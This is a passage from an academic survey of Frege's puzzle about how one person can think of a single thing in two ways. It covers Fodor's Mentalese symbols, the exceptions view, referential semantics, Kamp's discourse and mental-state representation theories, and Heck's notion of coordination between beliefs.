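Aydede and Robbins deny that choosing rationally requires any such belief about what one would prefer. In one of their examples, a shopper has a mint allergy that could kill her. She also needs to watch her cholesterol because of a heart condition, but avoiding mint matters more to her. She believes that orange-wrapped sweets contain cholesterol but no mint, and that green-wrapped ones probably contain neither but have a one in ten chance of containing mint. She sensibly takes an orange one, even though she thinks she would probably take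 a green one if she knew all the facts.

The argument fails even if all three premises are true. The premises support the conclusion that rational actions usually succeed, and that this is no accident. It doesn't follow that every rational action succeeds, so Oedipus need not have been acting abnormally when one of his actions failed. Aydede and Robbins think excluding every unsuccessful action from psychology would border on the absurd. They add that the story of Oedipus is compelling precisely because he has the same psychology as the rest of us.

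### Recognising a cat

Fodor also argued that certain mechanisms keep Frege cases rare. Heck cites Gabriel Segal's (1997) reply that no such mechanisms exist, and Heck sees no reason to think that Frege cases are unusual. Heck imagines sitting at a table in Harvard Square and watching people walk by. Some of them may be former colleagues whom Heck knows by name but not by sight, in which case Heck would be thinking about the same person in two ways without knowing it.

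How often Frege cases occur matters less than their role in recognition. Heck once saw a cat through the study window that looked very much like Joe, Heck's indoor cat. After a minute or two, Heck realised that it was Joe, who had got out. Until then, Heck was thinking of Joe both as the familiar pet and as the animal outside, without knowing that they were the same. If psychology cannot deal with Frege cases, it cannot explain how Heck came to judge that the animal was Joe.

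Heck argues that there would have been two ways of thinking about Joe even if recognition had been immediate, since one could still have wondered whether that animal was Joe. Recognition is pervasive in human thought, so a psychology that leaves it out would be badly incomplete. Heck mentions in a footnote that Fodor later abandoned the view that Frege cases are exceptions.

### Narrower versions of the exceptions view

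Susan Schneider (2005) keeps the view but says more about when exceptions occur. According to her principle, which Rupert quotes, a person will, other things being equal, appear to act irrationally towards a thing if she has two symbols for it, has not linked them as symbols for one thing, and needs to link them for her behaviour to succeed. The principle predicts that Oedipus will appear to act irrationally towards Jocasta but behave normally elsewhere.

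Aydede objected that Fodor had no workable way of saying when two people have the same mental symbol. Schneider's principle does not require one, because it concerns only how a pair of symbols relate within one person. She can explain why two people both fail to recognise Superman as long as each has some pair of unlinked symbols for him. According to a review of her later book, *The Language of Thought*, she identifies a symbol by the total role it plays in a person's computations, while its content still depends on its referent. Heck thinks that her version of the exceptions view is still open to the same objections as Fodor's.

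Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, offer a more recent defence, which concerns laws that involve two attitudes towards the same thing, such as a belief and a desire. Two attitudes are coordinated when a thinker takes them to be about the same thing without further inference. If a person meets a law's conditions only through uncoordinated attitudes, her failure to behave as the law predicts does not refute it. Almotahari and Gray compare this with the law that ravens are black, which albino ravens do not refute because an albino is a raven in a genetically non-standard way. They do not say that it is abnormal to have two ways of thinking about one thing.

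They also argue that a law mentioning modes of presentation would be worse than one mentioning only referents. Suppose Fred wants to be in Clemens's good favour, hears that Clemens is vain, and writes him a flattering letter. A Russellian explains this by the law that anyone who wants to be in a person's good favour and believes that person is vain will flatter him. The Fregean version adds that the belief and the desire must present the person in the same way.

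Almotahari and Gray compare the addition to the claim that pennies conduct electricity. Pennies do so because they are made of copper, not because they are pennies. Similarly, the particular mode of presentation makes no difference to Fred's action, since he would still have written the letter if he had thought of the man as Twain in both his belief and his desire.

A Fregean can accept this. Her general law requires only that the belief and the desire share some mode of presentation, and they still do if Fred thinks of the man as Twain in both. Sharing one does seem to make a difference, since Fred writes no letter if he wants to please Clemens and hears only that Twain is vain.

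The narrower exceptions view also does not explain what Heck learned in discovering that the animal outside was Joe. It treats some failures to act as exceptions, but a law stated only in terms of referents cannot distinguish that discovery from the trivial belief that Joe was Joe.

### Concepts as pairs

In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor distinguishes concepts from their contents. In *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles* (1998), Aydede represents a Fodorian concept as a pair ⟨referent, vehicle type⟩. Oedipus then has two concepts with the same content, ⟨this woman, J⟩ and ⟨this woman, M⟩. Fodor can agree with Fregeans that thinking of her as Jocasta involves a different concept from thinking of her as Mother, but he attributes the difference to the vehicle rather than the content.

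Fodor thought that vehicles could also avoid his objection to senses, which was that a person might grasp one sense in two ways. A symbol in the head can have effects there, so we can identify it by what it does when someone entertains it. If the effects differ, she is using a different symbol, so she cannot entertain one symbol in two ways.

When Aydede pressed him on the drawback of this solution, Fodor replied that "you don't get content explanations" where a creature's behaviour depends on its particular mode of presentation. Aydede finds this hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily explain what Oedipus did. They say he didn't know Jocasta was his mother, and they do not seem to be talking about the machinery in his brain.

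Fodor found further support for mental symbols in an example from the philosopher Benson Mates. Suppose that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that all bachelors are bachelors believes that all bachelors are bachelors. But somebody might doubt that whoever believes that all bachelors are bachelors believes that all bachelors are unmarried men. The two claims differ only in that the second replaces the final "bachelors" with a synonym. If synonyms have the same sense, a difference in sense cannot explain the doubt, but a difference in form can if BACHELOR and UNMARRIED MAN are different Mentalese expressions.

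A Fregean can deny that the expressions are synonyms, since someone can apparently accept one claim and doubt the other. But philosophers can probably raise such doubts about almost any pair of words, so she might end up with no synonyms. Alternatively, she can say that the doubter doesn't fully understand the words. She faces much the same choice with Heck's example of the two symbols for "or".

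### One Paderewski, two symbols

Kripke showed in 1979 that the puzzle can arise with a single name, so it does not depend on someone having two names, as Twain did. Peter hears about a pianist named Paderewski and concludes that Paderewski had musical talent. Later, in different company, he hears about a Polish statesman named Paderewski. Peter thinks that politicians have no musical talent, so he assumes that this is another man and concludes that Paderewski had none. The two were the same man, Ignacy Paderewski, a pianist who became prime minister of Poland.

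Peter sincerely accepts both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent". By Kripke's principle of Disquotation, he believes both. We cannot explain his mistake by saying that he attaches different thoughts to different names, because he has only one name.

In chapter 3 of *LOT 2* (2008), the sequel to his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, Fodor argues that Mentalese can solve both this puzzle and Frege's. Peter has one public name for Paderewski but two Mentalese names, P1 and P2. His belief box contains P1 HAD TALENT and NOT (P2 HAD TALENT). A process that detects contradictions by their form looks for the same sentence with and without NOT, so it would miss this one, because P1 HAD TALENT and P2 HAD TALENT are different sentences. Peter's reasoning is therefore in order, even though his beliefs cannot both be true.

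Heck's distinction between beliefs and belief reports helps with the case of Peter. The question "Does Peter believe that Paderewski had musical talent?" doesn't specify which of Peter's mental symbols for Paderewski it concerns. Fodor can describe Peter's state of mind fully without deciding whether the answer is yes or no. He can also explain the case of Bob, who thinks that there are two Noam Chomskys, by saying that Bob has two symbols, even though Bob associates the same information with each.

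But Fodor still needs to say what makes P1 and P2 different symbols. The numerals are only our notation. If we attribute two symbols to Peter only because he fails to connect his thoughts about Paderewski, we cannot use the two symbols to explain why he fails. Some other fact about his mind or brain would have to distinguish the symbols.

In a review of *LOT 2*, Wilson criticizes much of the book but considers its computational approach to Frege's problem one of its strengths. *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of what Fodor says about that problem is mistaken.

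### Why it feels like a difference in content

Many people who accept that Fred has two symbols still feel that his beliefs differ in content. Rupert quotes an argument for this from Jesse Prinz. Prinz argues that we tell such beliefs apart by considering what the thinker would infer from them, not by checking the form of the thinker's mental symbols. He concludes that what distinguishes the beliefs must be a kind of content connected with inference.

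Rupert replies that inferences help us find out what words refer to, and that we mistake these inferences for part of the words' meaning. If a parent points at a zebra and says, "Look at the fep zebra," a child is unlikely to think that "fep" means striped, since all zebras are striped and the word would add nothing. If the parent instead says, "Look at the fep animal," the child may well think it means striped. Children learn many words through such inferences, and Rupert suggests that they also assume, as a rule of thumb, that two words refer to different things if adults draw different inferences from them.

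The rule is useful but sometimes goes wrong. A child who has learned in separate situations what uncles and brothers are typically like may refuse to believe that Uncle Henry is her father's brother. Rupert thinks adults make a subtler version of this mistake about "Twain" and "Clemens". We know people draw different conclusions from the two names, so we assume the names differ in content. He argues that we acquire concepts, including the concept of content, in ways that encourage the same mistake.

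Rupert also explains how vehicles can matter to ordinary explanations of behaviour even when nobody knows anything about them. In his example, a villain is approaching a crowd and Superman is nearby, dressed as the reporter Clark Kent. Most people who do not know his secret run away. Each of them has two symbols for him, but the only active one is connected to beliefs that he is mild-mannered and lacks confidence, and people generally do not ask such a man to fight a villain.

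Different runners need not have the same two symbols. Rupert can describe what the runners share by the Russellian contents of the beliefs connected to their active symbols. He calls this solution "quasi-syntactic" because it appeals both to the forms of symbols and to the contents of other beliefs. When we say that the people who ran didn't believe that Superman was present, we choose the name "Superman" because it helps to predict their behaviour. This can work even if we don't know that we are keeping track of mental symbols, which gives Fodor's side an answer to Aydede's point about how people explain Oedipus's marriage.

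Rupert's diagnosis shows that we would probably have the feeling even if the contents were the same, but not that they are the same. He acknowledges that the defence partly depends on a causal theory of content. The diagnosis also does not directly affect Heck's argument from Fred's grief, which does not rest on intuitions about belief reports.

### Purely referential semantics

In *Minds without Meanings* (2015), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that cognitive science should do without meanings. On their view, which they call purely referential semantics, mental symbols refer to things but have no sense or other meaning. They think that reference, understood as a causal relation, is the only notion of content that a natural science of the mind can use. In their standard example, light from an object reaches someone's eyes and causes a mental symbol that refers to the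 object.

Pylyshyn had argued earlier that people can visually track a thing before they have any idea what it is. In *Minds with meanings (pace Fodor and Pylyshyn)*, Piattelli-Palmarini (2020) rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's proposal that we can label things through such causal relations and build an entire vocabulary this way.

Frank Jackson's review of *Minds without Meanings* concentrates on words that refer to nothing. There are no unicorns and no griffins, so "unicorn" and "griffin" have the same, empty reference. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that this looks like a counterexample, but they treat our intuition that the words differ in meaning as fallible evidence. Jackson replies that he does not need the intuition, because people who believed in unicorns made a different claim about the world from people who believed in griffins, and we have different reasons for rejecting each claim. Similarly,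 a mathematician marking an exam needs to know whether a question is about frictionless planes or ideal gases, because the correct answers differ.

Appealing to vehicles helps less here than it did with Oedipus. Fodor can say that UNICORN and GRIFFIN are different symbols, but we cannot learn from this how their users took the world to be. With J and M, he could at least say that both symbols stood for the same woman and that Oedipus's mistake was failing to connect them. Someone who believes in both unicorns and griffins has not failed to connect two symbols for one thing.

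Jackson also objects to what Fodor and Pylyshyn say about paramecia, single-celled creatures too small to see without a microscope. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that people could have referred to paramecia before microscopes existed, and they explain how by pointing out that microscopes later provided a causal chain from paramecia to our mental symbols. But this explains only how people could refer to paramecia after microscopes were invented. A scientist who had predicted their existence would already have been referring to them, since the microscope would have confirmed her prediction.

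Fodor suggests that symbols could refer to properties as well as to things. The property of being a unicorn differs from the property of being a griffin, even though nothing has either. "Creature with a liver" and "creature with a kidney" might apply to exactly the same animals and still refer to different properties. Jackson, who defends a theory of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn reject, asks how different this view would be from traditional theories of meaning.

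His proposal may also help with Oedipus, if M refers to the property of being his mother. It is less clear how the proposal would help with "Twain" and "Clemens", unless each name refers to a property as well as the man. If the names refer only to him, Fodor and Pylyshyn still need two symbols to explain Fred's grief.

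## Kamp's account of how minds represent individuals

On Fodor's theory, Oedipus's symbols J and M stand for Jocasta without describing her. The Dutch philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp holds that a mental representation of a person or thing has several parts. Some describe the individual, and others record how the thinker came into contact with it. Kamp's theory grew out of an account of how readers understand texts.

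### A man and his donkey

In the text "Bill owns a donkey. He beats it", the word "it" refers back to "a donkey", but that phrase doesn't name a particular animal, so "it" has no referent to inherit. The text is true if there is a donkey that Bill owns and beats. We can't get this result by finding a proposition for each sentence and joining the two, because "He beats it" does not express a complete proposition on its own.

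Kamp's solution, Discourse Representation Theory or DRT, appeared in 1981. Kamp (2022), in *The links of causal chains*, introduces it with this text. A reader turns the first sentence into a structure with two parts. One is a set of discourse referents, markers that stand for individuals, and the other is a set of conditions on them. With the markers before a colon and the conditions after it, the structure is:

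- ⟨b, d : Bill(b), donkey(d), owns(b, d)⟩

For the second sentence, the reader introduces a marker x for "he" and a marker z for "it", and looks in the first structure for markers to identify them with:

- ⟨x, z : x = b, z = d, beats(x, z)⟩

Merging the two gives a structure for the whole text:

- ⟨b, d, x, z : Bill(b), donkey(d), owns(b, d), x = b, z = d, beats(x, z)⟩

A model specifies which individuals there are, which of them are donkeys, who owns what, and so on. The structure is true in a model if and only if we can assign an individual to each marker so that all the conditions hold. For example, b and x might stand for Bill, and d and z for a grey donkey he owns and beats.

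The same approach works for "If Bill owns a donkey, he beats it". The "if" clause and the main clause each get a structure, and the sentence is true if every assignment that satisfies the first structure can be extended to one that satisfies the second. So the sentence is true only if Bill beats every donkey he owns, even though it contains "a donkey" rather than "every donkey".

Kamp (2020), in *Trying to see and say where I am, have been*, traces this theory to 1978, when a colleague asked him to explain the difference between two French past tenses. Scholars had said that one was for momentary events and the other for events or states that last. Kamp concluded that the difference could not lie in the events themselves, since an event that takes hours can be a single point in a story. He also noticed that these tenses, like the pronoun "it", connect a sentence with earlier ones. He sums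 up his approach as "Content equals Context", meaning that the structure a reader has built so far gives the truth conditions of the text up to that point and is also the context for interpreting the next sentence.

### Nine marbles in the bag

Kamp was attracted from the start to the view that people have such structures in their heads, and he still holds it "up to a point", though more guardedly. Others who used DRT in their work, such as Barbara Partee and Bart Geurts, doubted that it describes anything mental.

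Partee gives an example involving ten marbles. If someone says, "One of the marbles is not in the bag. It is under the sofa," we easily understand "it" to refer to the missing marble. But if she says, "Nine of the marbles are in the bag. It is under the sofa," we can't readily interpret "it" that way. The two opening sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a theory that assigns them only truth conditions cannot explain the difference. In DRT, only the structure for the first opening sentence contains a marker for the missing marble.

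However, some theories explain the difference without such structures. *Introduction to MSDRT* (Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester, 2022) mentions Irene Heim's file change semantics and the dynamic semantics of Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, which are meant to make the same predictions about pronouns. In theories of this kind, a listener's information is a set of pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and an assignment of individuals to variables. The meaning of a sentence, called its context change potential, is the change it makes to such a set. The two opening sentences rule out the same worlds, but only the first also assigns the missing marble to a variable, which "it" can then pick up.

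So Partee's example shows that the meaning of a sentence includes more than its truth conditions, but not that readers build structures like Kamp's. A defender of mental structures would surely be right that nobody could hold a vast set of possible worlds in her head without some vehicle, but this leaves open what the vehicle is like.

### Beliefs and desires that share a marker

Kamp's later theory, Mental State Discourse Representation Theory (MSDRT), is explicitly about mental states. It began as an alternative to a simple and influential account by Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed in 1962 to describe what a person believes by the set of possible worlds compatible with all her beliefs. On this account, she believes that snow is white if snow is white in every world in the set.

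Kamp objects that this leaves out how she represents what she believes. We often report people's beliefs and desires to explain their actions, and people decide how to act by reasoning from their beliefs and desires as they represent them. Heck rejects the naïve view of Fred's grief for a similar reason.

In MSDRT, a description of a mental state contains several structures of the kind found in DRT, each with a label for the type of attitude. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester give the example of a person who thinks she sees a gold coin in front of her, wants to have it and intends to pick it up. Leaving out the times, her state is:

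- BELIEF ⟨x : gold coin(x), x lies in front of me⟩
- DESIRE ⟨∅ : I have x⟩
- INTENTION ⟨∅ : I pick x up⟩

The sign ∅ means that a structure introduces no marker of its own. The desire and the intention use the marker x from the belief, so she wants the coin she believes to be there, not just any coin. This analysis works even if there is no coin. Merging the three structures, as we did with the sentences about Bill, would wrongly represent her as believing that she already has the coin.

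### What an entity representation contains

Many of our thoughts are about people and things we already know. For these, Kamp adds entity representations, of which he thinks each of us has a large stock. Besides people and places, they can represent trees, tools, events and even our own thoughts. In Kamp's definition, an entity representation has three components:

1. A marker of its own, which can occur in the contents of beliefs, desires and other attitudes.
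2. A description, which includes what sort of thing the individual is and any names the thinker takes it to have. Roughly, it contains what she treats as essential to the individual. Her other opinions about it are separate beliefs that use the marker.
3. A set of anchors, which record causal relations between the representation and the individual.

A perceptual anchor records that the thinker is seeing or has seen the individual. If she recognises it later, she adds another anchor to her existing representation. A vicarious anchor records that somebody else has referred to the individual. Kamp describes how his mother used to tell him about the apartment in Berlin's Charlottenburg district where she spent her first nine years. He never saw it or knew its address, but he could think about it because his representation had vicarious anchors to hers.

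Anchors are records in the thinker's mind, so they can be wrong. Someone who sees a mirage may form a representation with a perceptual anchor although nothing was there. If the anchors are correct, the representation refers to the individual they derive from, and a belief that uses the representation's marker has a singular content. A belief that Julia is in Paris is then about Julia and Paris themselves, like a Russellian proposition.

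### Two representations of Venus

Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester apply this to the Greek philosopher Thales, assuming that he took Hesperus and Phosphorus to be two different bodies. In simplified form, the relevant part of his mind contains:

- ENTITY h; description: heavenly body(h), named(h, "Hesperus"); anchor: I saw h after sunset
- ENTITY p; description: heavenly body(p), named(p, "Phosphorus"); anchor: I saw p before dawn
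- BELIEF ⟨∅ : h ≠ p⟩
- BELIEF ⟨∅ : p is sometimes visible before dawn, p is never visible after dusk⟩

A reference function, REF, maps the markers to things in the world. Here REF(h) = REF(p) = Venus. So the singular content of Thales's first belief is that Venus is distinct from Venus, which could not be true. But he cannot notice this by examining his thoughts, because he uses two markers for Venus.

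The photographer who left her camera in its bag is in the same position. She believes ⟨∅ : h is in the sky⟩ and wants ⟨∅ : I photograph p⟩. If the belief and the desire had the same marker, they would be coordinated, and she would take a picture.

When a thinker like Thales learns the truth, he has to merge the two entity representations into one:

- ENTITY v; description: heavenly body(v), named(v, "Hesperus"), named(v, "Phosphorus"); anchors: I saw v after sunset, I saw v before dawn

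The new marker v replaces h and p in all his attitudes. His belief that h ≠ p would become v ≠ v, so he must give it up. He must also give up the belief that Phosphorus is never visible after dusk, since he has seen v then. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester say that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet studied how such revisions relate to the general theory of belief revision.

On Fodor's account, Oedipus keeps both of his symbols when he learns who Jocasta is, whereas Thales merges his two representations into one. Merging suits people who know the identity well and no longer have to infer anything from it, but it is less suited to somebody who has only begun to suspect that Hesperus is Phosphorus. She still needs both representations to wonder whether this is true, and perhaps also if she accepts the identity but may later change her mind.

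Heck's example of the cat Joe raises the same difficulty. Heck did not at first recognise the animal outside as Joe, and Kamp could say that Heck formed a second representation of Joe and later merged it with the first. If Heck had recognised Joe at once, there would have been only one representation, with a new perceptual anchor. But Heck holds that there would have been two ways of thinking about Joe even then. Perhaps Kamp could reply that a second representation forms only when Heck wonders whether the animal is Joe, and that to wonder this is to wonder whether the new anchor belongs with the old ones.

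Fred Landman, another semanticist, gave an early treatment of such identity puzzles in the 1980s. In his theory, we keep track of partial information by hanging properties on "pegs". Two pegs can become one when we learn that they stand for the same thing. This resembles Kamp's merging of representations, but pegs belong to a state of information, which different people could share, rather than to a particular person's mind.

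People also make the opposite mistake. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester admit they once believed that the John Williams who composed the music for *Star Wars* was also the classical guitarist John Williams. Someone who makes this mistake has one representation with anchors to two men, which Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester think is hardly better than having no anchors at all. To correct the mistake, she has to split the representation and decide which of her beliefs are about which man.

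### Reporting what Lois thinks

Lois Lane's state of mind is now easy to describe. She has two representations of the same man, one with the name "Superman" and the other with the name "Clark Kent". She believes he is wonderful under the first and a fool under the second. It is harder to explain why "Lois thinks Superman is wonderful" is true and "Lois thinks Clark Kent is wonderful" seems false.

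In MSDRT, an attitude report relates a person to a description of part of her mental state and a set of links between markers in that description and markers outside it. If the speaker's marker for Julia is j′ and the marker attributed to Fred is j, the link ⟨j, j′⟩ ensures that Fred's belief is about the woman the speaker has in mind.

These links are often all that a report requires. In an example from Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester, a colleague of the speaker saw a woman named Ellen at a party and came to ask who she was. The speaker can tell a friend that the colleague thinks Ellen is cute, even though the colleague does not know her name, because his representation and the speaker's stand for the same person.

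But this rule allows too much in Lois's case. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester consider two kinds of speaker. In the story, most people in Metropolis share Lois's mistake. They have two representations, each linked by communication to the corresponding one of Lois's, so they naturally use the right name when they report her beliefs. A reader of the story knows there is only one man and has one representation, which carries both names and refers to the same man as both of Lois's. If sameness of reference were enough, the reader could use either name to report either belief.

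The obvious remedy is to require the reader to use "Superman" for beliefs that involve Lois's Superman representation and "Clark Kent" for the others. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester think this is right when speakers know the other person's state of mind in detail. They don't know how to extend it to cases where speakers know less, and doubt that a reasonably concise general rule exists.

Suppose an ancient Greek has seen Hesperus many times but never Phosphorus. If we report this by saying that he thinks he has seen Venus many times and thinks he has never seen Venus, he sounds confused. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester suggest that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" work so well in philosophers' examples partly because philosophers have a convention for using them.

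Kripke's Peter has two representations with the same name, "Paderewski", so it is odd to say that he thinks Paderewski is different from Paderewski. Speakers can solve this by saying that he thinks Paderewski the pianist is different from Paderewski the politician. Peter would recognise each of these longer expressions as a label for only one of his representations.

### A planet that was never there

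In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, yet it seems true that Le Verrier assumed that Vulcan was closer to the sun than Mercury, and false that he assumed it was farther away.

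Le Verrier proposed each planet without having seen it or heard of it from anyone else. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester therefore add descriptive anchors, which require the individual to be the only thing that fits a description, such as "the planet that causes these irregularities". If exactly one thing fits when the thinker adopts the anchor, the representation refers to that thing from then on. Otherwise, it has no referent.

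They also add a fourth component to entity representations, which marks whether the thinker takes the individual to be real, takes it not to be real, or is unsure. Le Verrier's representation of Vulcan is marked +real, while an astronomer today may have one with the same name marked −real.

When a speaker says that Le Verrier assumed that Vulcan was closer to the sun than Mercury, she links her representation of Vulcan to his without implying that either refers to anything. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester call this a D-link. The same kind of link lets a mother talk with her son about Santa Claus, even though only he believes in Santa. The speaker's report about Le Verrier can be correct because it matches his state of mind, whether or not Vulcan exists.

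Kamp's account lets him say more about empty names than Fodor and Pylyshyn could say about unicorns and griffins. Le Verrier's representation of Vulcan has a description and a descriptive anchor, from which we can learn how he took the world to be. Jackson complained that we could not learn this from a mere difference between two symbols.

### How a name travels

Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that a name begins with a kind of baptism, in which someone gives it to a person or thing, and then passes from speaker to speaker. It refers to that person or thing rather than to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it. Kamp uses entity representations to explain how speakers give names and pass them on.

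Suppose someone mentions that she has been reading a short story by Gogol, and her listener has never heard the name. He forms a representation with the label "Gogol" and gives it a vicarious anchor, which marks it as standing for whoever she was referring to. He can now think about Gogol, and believe that she has been reading one of his stories, without knowing anything that distinguishes Gogol from other writers.

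Let *R*₀ be her representation and *R*₁ his. If he adds the anchor at time *t*₁, the conversation creates the link ⟨*R*₀, *R*₁, *t*₁⟩. All such links for a given name and its bearer form a network. A chain that accounts for a later speaker's command of the name is a sequence of links from the network:

⟨*R*₀, *R*₁, *t*₁⟩, ⟨*R*₁, *R*₂, *t*₂⟩, …, ⟨*R*ₙ₋₁, *R*ₙ, *t*ₙ⟩

The times must be in order, the last representation must belong to the speaker, and the owner of the first must have been present at the baptism.

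A person usually has many such chains for a name, and some may be short. Kamp imagines somebody who has often heard people talk about Mozart and then reads the biography by Georg von Nissen. Von Nissen married Mozart's widow, Constanze, who knew Mozart's father. So a chain with three links can connect a reader today to Mozart's baptism.

As Kamp reads Kripke, a new link arises only when someone learns a name. Kamp holds that one also arises each time a person correctly interprets a name she already knows. These links help keep speakers' uses of the name consistent. But if a friend mentions one Julia and the listener thinks of another, the listener adds an anchor to the wrong representation, which then has anchors to both women.

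Kamp excludes misunderstandings from his definition by including only links between representations of the same individual. The definition describes how speakers pass on reference when communication succeeds, and it relies on anchors to explain why two representations have the same referent. Kamp also leaves open which of Peter's two representations should explain his command of "Paderewski".

Frege thought that people need to share senses to communicate. On Kamp's account, a speaker and her listener can communicate even if they have quite different ideas about Gogol, as long as their representations are linked in the right way. This removes one reason for introducing senses, but not the reason based on the example of Fred and the photographer.

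### Vehicle or sense?

Entity representations resemble vehicles in many ways. They are parts of particular people's minds, and two of them can have the same referent. The beliefs in which their markers occur have singular contents, so Thales can have two beliefs with the same singular content, one using h and the other using p.

Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester attribute what a representation contributes to a person's reasoning and planning to what they call its doxastic import, rather than to the difference between two markers. They find the doxastic import by combining the description with the anchors the thinker is still aware of. For Thales's h, it would be roughly that there is a heavenly body named "Hesperus" that he has seen after sunset. This is a content. It can be true or false, it differs from the doxastic import of p, and it is available even if the representation has no referent.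 In these respects it resembles a Fregean sense, though it includes a record of the thinker's own experiences, and Frege wanted senses to be public.

Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester also use the term "individual concept", but more narrowly than in possible-world semantics, where it means a function from worlds to individuals. In that sense, the individual concept for "the first man to run a mile in less than four minutes" picks out Roger Bannister in our world and other runners in other worlds. Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester use the term for representations of things that people plan, hope for or fear. In their example, a woman reminds a friend of the house she and her husband wanted to build on the Cornish coast twenty years earlier, and tells him that they finally built it. Her representation was at first an individual concept and now stands for a real house. It was part of her mind throughout,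 and her friend could share it only in the sense of having a linked representation of his own.

Bob remembers exactly the same things about each of his two Noam Chomskys, so his case tests how much doxastic import explains. The anchors from the two conversations he overheard may still be in his mind, but if he is no longer aware of them, they do not contribute to doxastic import. His two representations then have the same doxastic import, yet he can still think that one man is not the other.

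Kamp can still describe Bob's state, because it contains two markers. Even if we replace both representations with their doxastic imports, we get a structure with markers x and y, the same conditions on each, and the condition x ≠ y. Exchanging x and y would not change this structure, so only the presence of two markers separates one Chomsky from the other. Bob's case therefore favours a vehicle view, or at least an account of how thoughts relate to each other. The case of Vulcan favours something more like sense, because the description matters there.

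Kamp also claims less than Fodor about how the brain works. For most of their formal theory, Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester assume that mental states have the same form as the structures they use to describe them, but they treat this as a simplification and later consider alternatives. They don't explain what distinguishes two markers in one person's mind, other than the letters we use for them. Fodor faced the same question about Peter's symbols P1 and P2.

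### Mental files and attitudes other than belief

Many philosophers use the metaphor of a mental file for what Kamp calls an entity representation. Kamp considers his notion closest to François Recanati's (*Mental Files*, 2012). For Recanati, a file contains information about an object, but it refers to that object because the thinker stands in a suitable relation to it, such as seeing it, not because the information fits. A file can therefore contain many errors and still refer to the right object. Recanati holds that files serve as modes of presentation, so he is more explicit than Kamp in giving this role to a kind of vehicle.

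Recanati also distinguishes regular files from indexed files, which represent how somebody else thinks of a thing. The mother who doesn't believe in Santa has an indexed file for the Santa her son believes in. Kamp thinks MSDRT can treat this as her attributing an entity representation to her son.

In 2008, Dilip Ninan raised a problem about attitudes other than belief. Suppose the person looking at the gold coin imagines that she has never seen it. What she imagines is possible. But if her way of thinking of the coin, as the one she sees, is part of what she imagines, then she imagines seeing a coin she has never seen. What someone believes about an object seldom conflicts in this way with how she thinks of it, so a theory that works for belief may fail for imagination.

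The problem affects MSDRT because attitudes can borrow markers from beliefs:

- BELIEF ⟨x : gold coin(x), I see x⟩
- IMAGINATION ⟨∅ : I have never seen x⟩

Kamp and Learnihan-Sylvester interpret such attitudes with context change potentials, as in dynamic semantics. To interpret x in the second structure, we start with the possibilities that the belief leaves open, together with the coin that x stands for in each. She sees the coin in all of these possibilities, so if we keep only those in which she has never seen it, none remain.

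Emar Maier argued in 2017 that Kamp's theory cannot handle attitudes that conflict in this way, and proposed interpreting them with two possibilities instead of one. In her case, a possibility *v*, in which her beliefs are true, determines which coin x stands for. We then check whether, in the possibility *w* that she imagines, she has never seen that coin. She must have seen the coin in *v* but not in *w*, so there is no contradiction. The function F(*v*, *w*) in Chalmers's theory separates the same two roles.

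If x belonged to an entity representation of a real coin, she could imagine the singular proposition that she has never seen that coin, which is consistent. But this solution is not available if she is hallucinating, and the contradiction returns if we replace the representation with its doxastic import. On Maier's proposal, which also covers these cases, her description of the coin helps determine which coin her imagining is about without being part of what she imagines.

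## When two thoughts use the same vehicle

Fodor can say that Peter has two symbols for Paderewski, and Kamp that Bob has two markers for Noam Chomsky. Neither has explained what makes them two rather than one. For a Fregean, two thoughts present a thing in the same way if they share a sense. If vehicles are to explain this instead of senses, there must be a fact about when two thoughts use the same vehicle. Frege's puzzle arises within a single mind, so it makes sense to start there. Whether two people can use the same vehicle is a harder question, and it matters because we explain what crowds do by saying what they believe.

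### What sense contributes to Frege's solution

Heck divides Frege's solution into two steps. First, Fred thinks of one man under two senses, so his beliefs about the man fall into two groups, which are connected differently to his other beliefs. Second, these connections explain why what the grocer said led him to conclude that his neighbour had died, while the newspaper did not. Sense matters only to the first step, and only in whether two senses are the same or different. If something else set up the same connections, the second step would work just as well without sense.

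Perhaps Fred's other beliefs could explain the change. Heck adapts a suggestion from David Braun, a Russellian, that Fred learned from the grocer that his eccentric neighbour had died. The naïve theorist can agree that Fred did not believe this before. But Fred had always believed that Clemens was his neighbour and, on the naïve view, had believed since reading the paper that Clemens was dead. The theorist must still explain why Fred put the two together only after talking to the grocer. Saying that he learned that the person named "Sam Clemens" had died doesn't help, because he already knew Clemens by that name. Both proposals explain one Frege case by appealing to another.

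We also can't say that Fred keeps his beliefs about Twain and Clemens in separate compartments. If he believes that Clemens admired Twain, he can conclude from the newspaper that someone his neighbour admired has died. Whatever replaces sense has to let him use the two sets of beliefs together without letting him treat them as being about one man.

### Coordination between beliefs

Heck proposes that Fred's beliefs stand in what Heck calls formal relations. This is the coordination that Almotahari and Gray appealed to in defending Fodor. Two of Fred's beliefs are coordinated if he can use them together in an inference that takes it for granted that they concern the same thing. Compare these two arguments:

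- If Clemens has died, then Martha is upset. Martha is upset. So Clemens has died.
- If Twain has died, then Martha is upset. Martha is upset. So Clemens has died.

The argument that mentions only Clemens is a common fallacy, since Martha may be upset about something else, but we can understand how someone might fall for it. The argument that switches from Twain to Clemens makes no sense as reasoning unless the reasoner also believes that they are the same man. So an argument can be coordinated and still be invalid.

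To connect two beliefs about Clemens, Fred must at some point simply reason as if he were thinking of one man. If he needed a third belief, that Clemens is Clemens, to connect them, he would also need further beliefs to connect the Clemens of the third belief with the Clemens of the first two, and so on without end.

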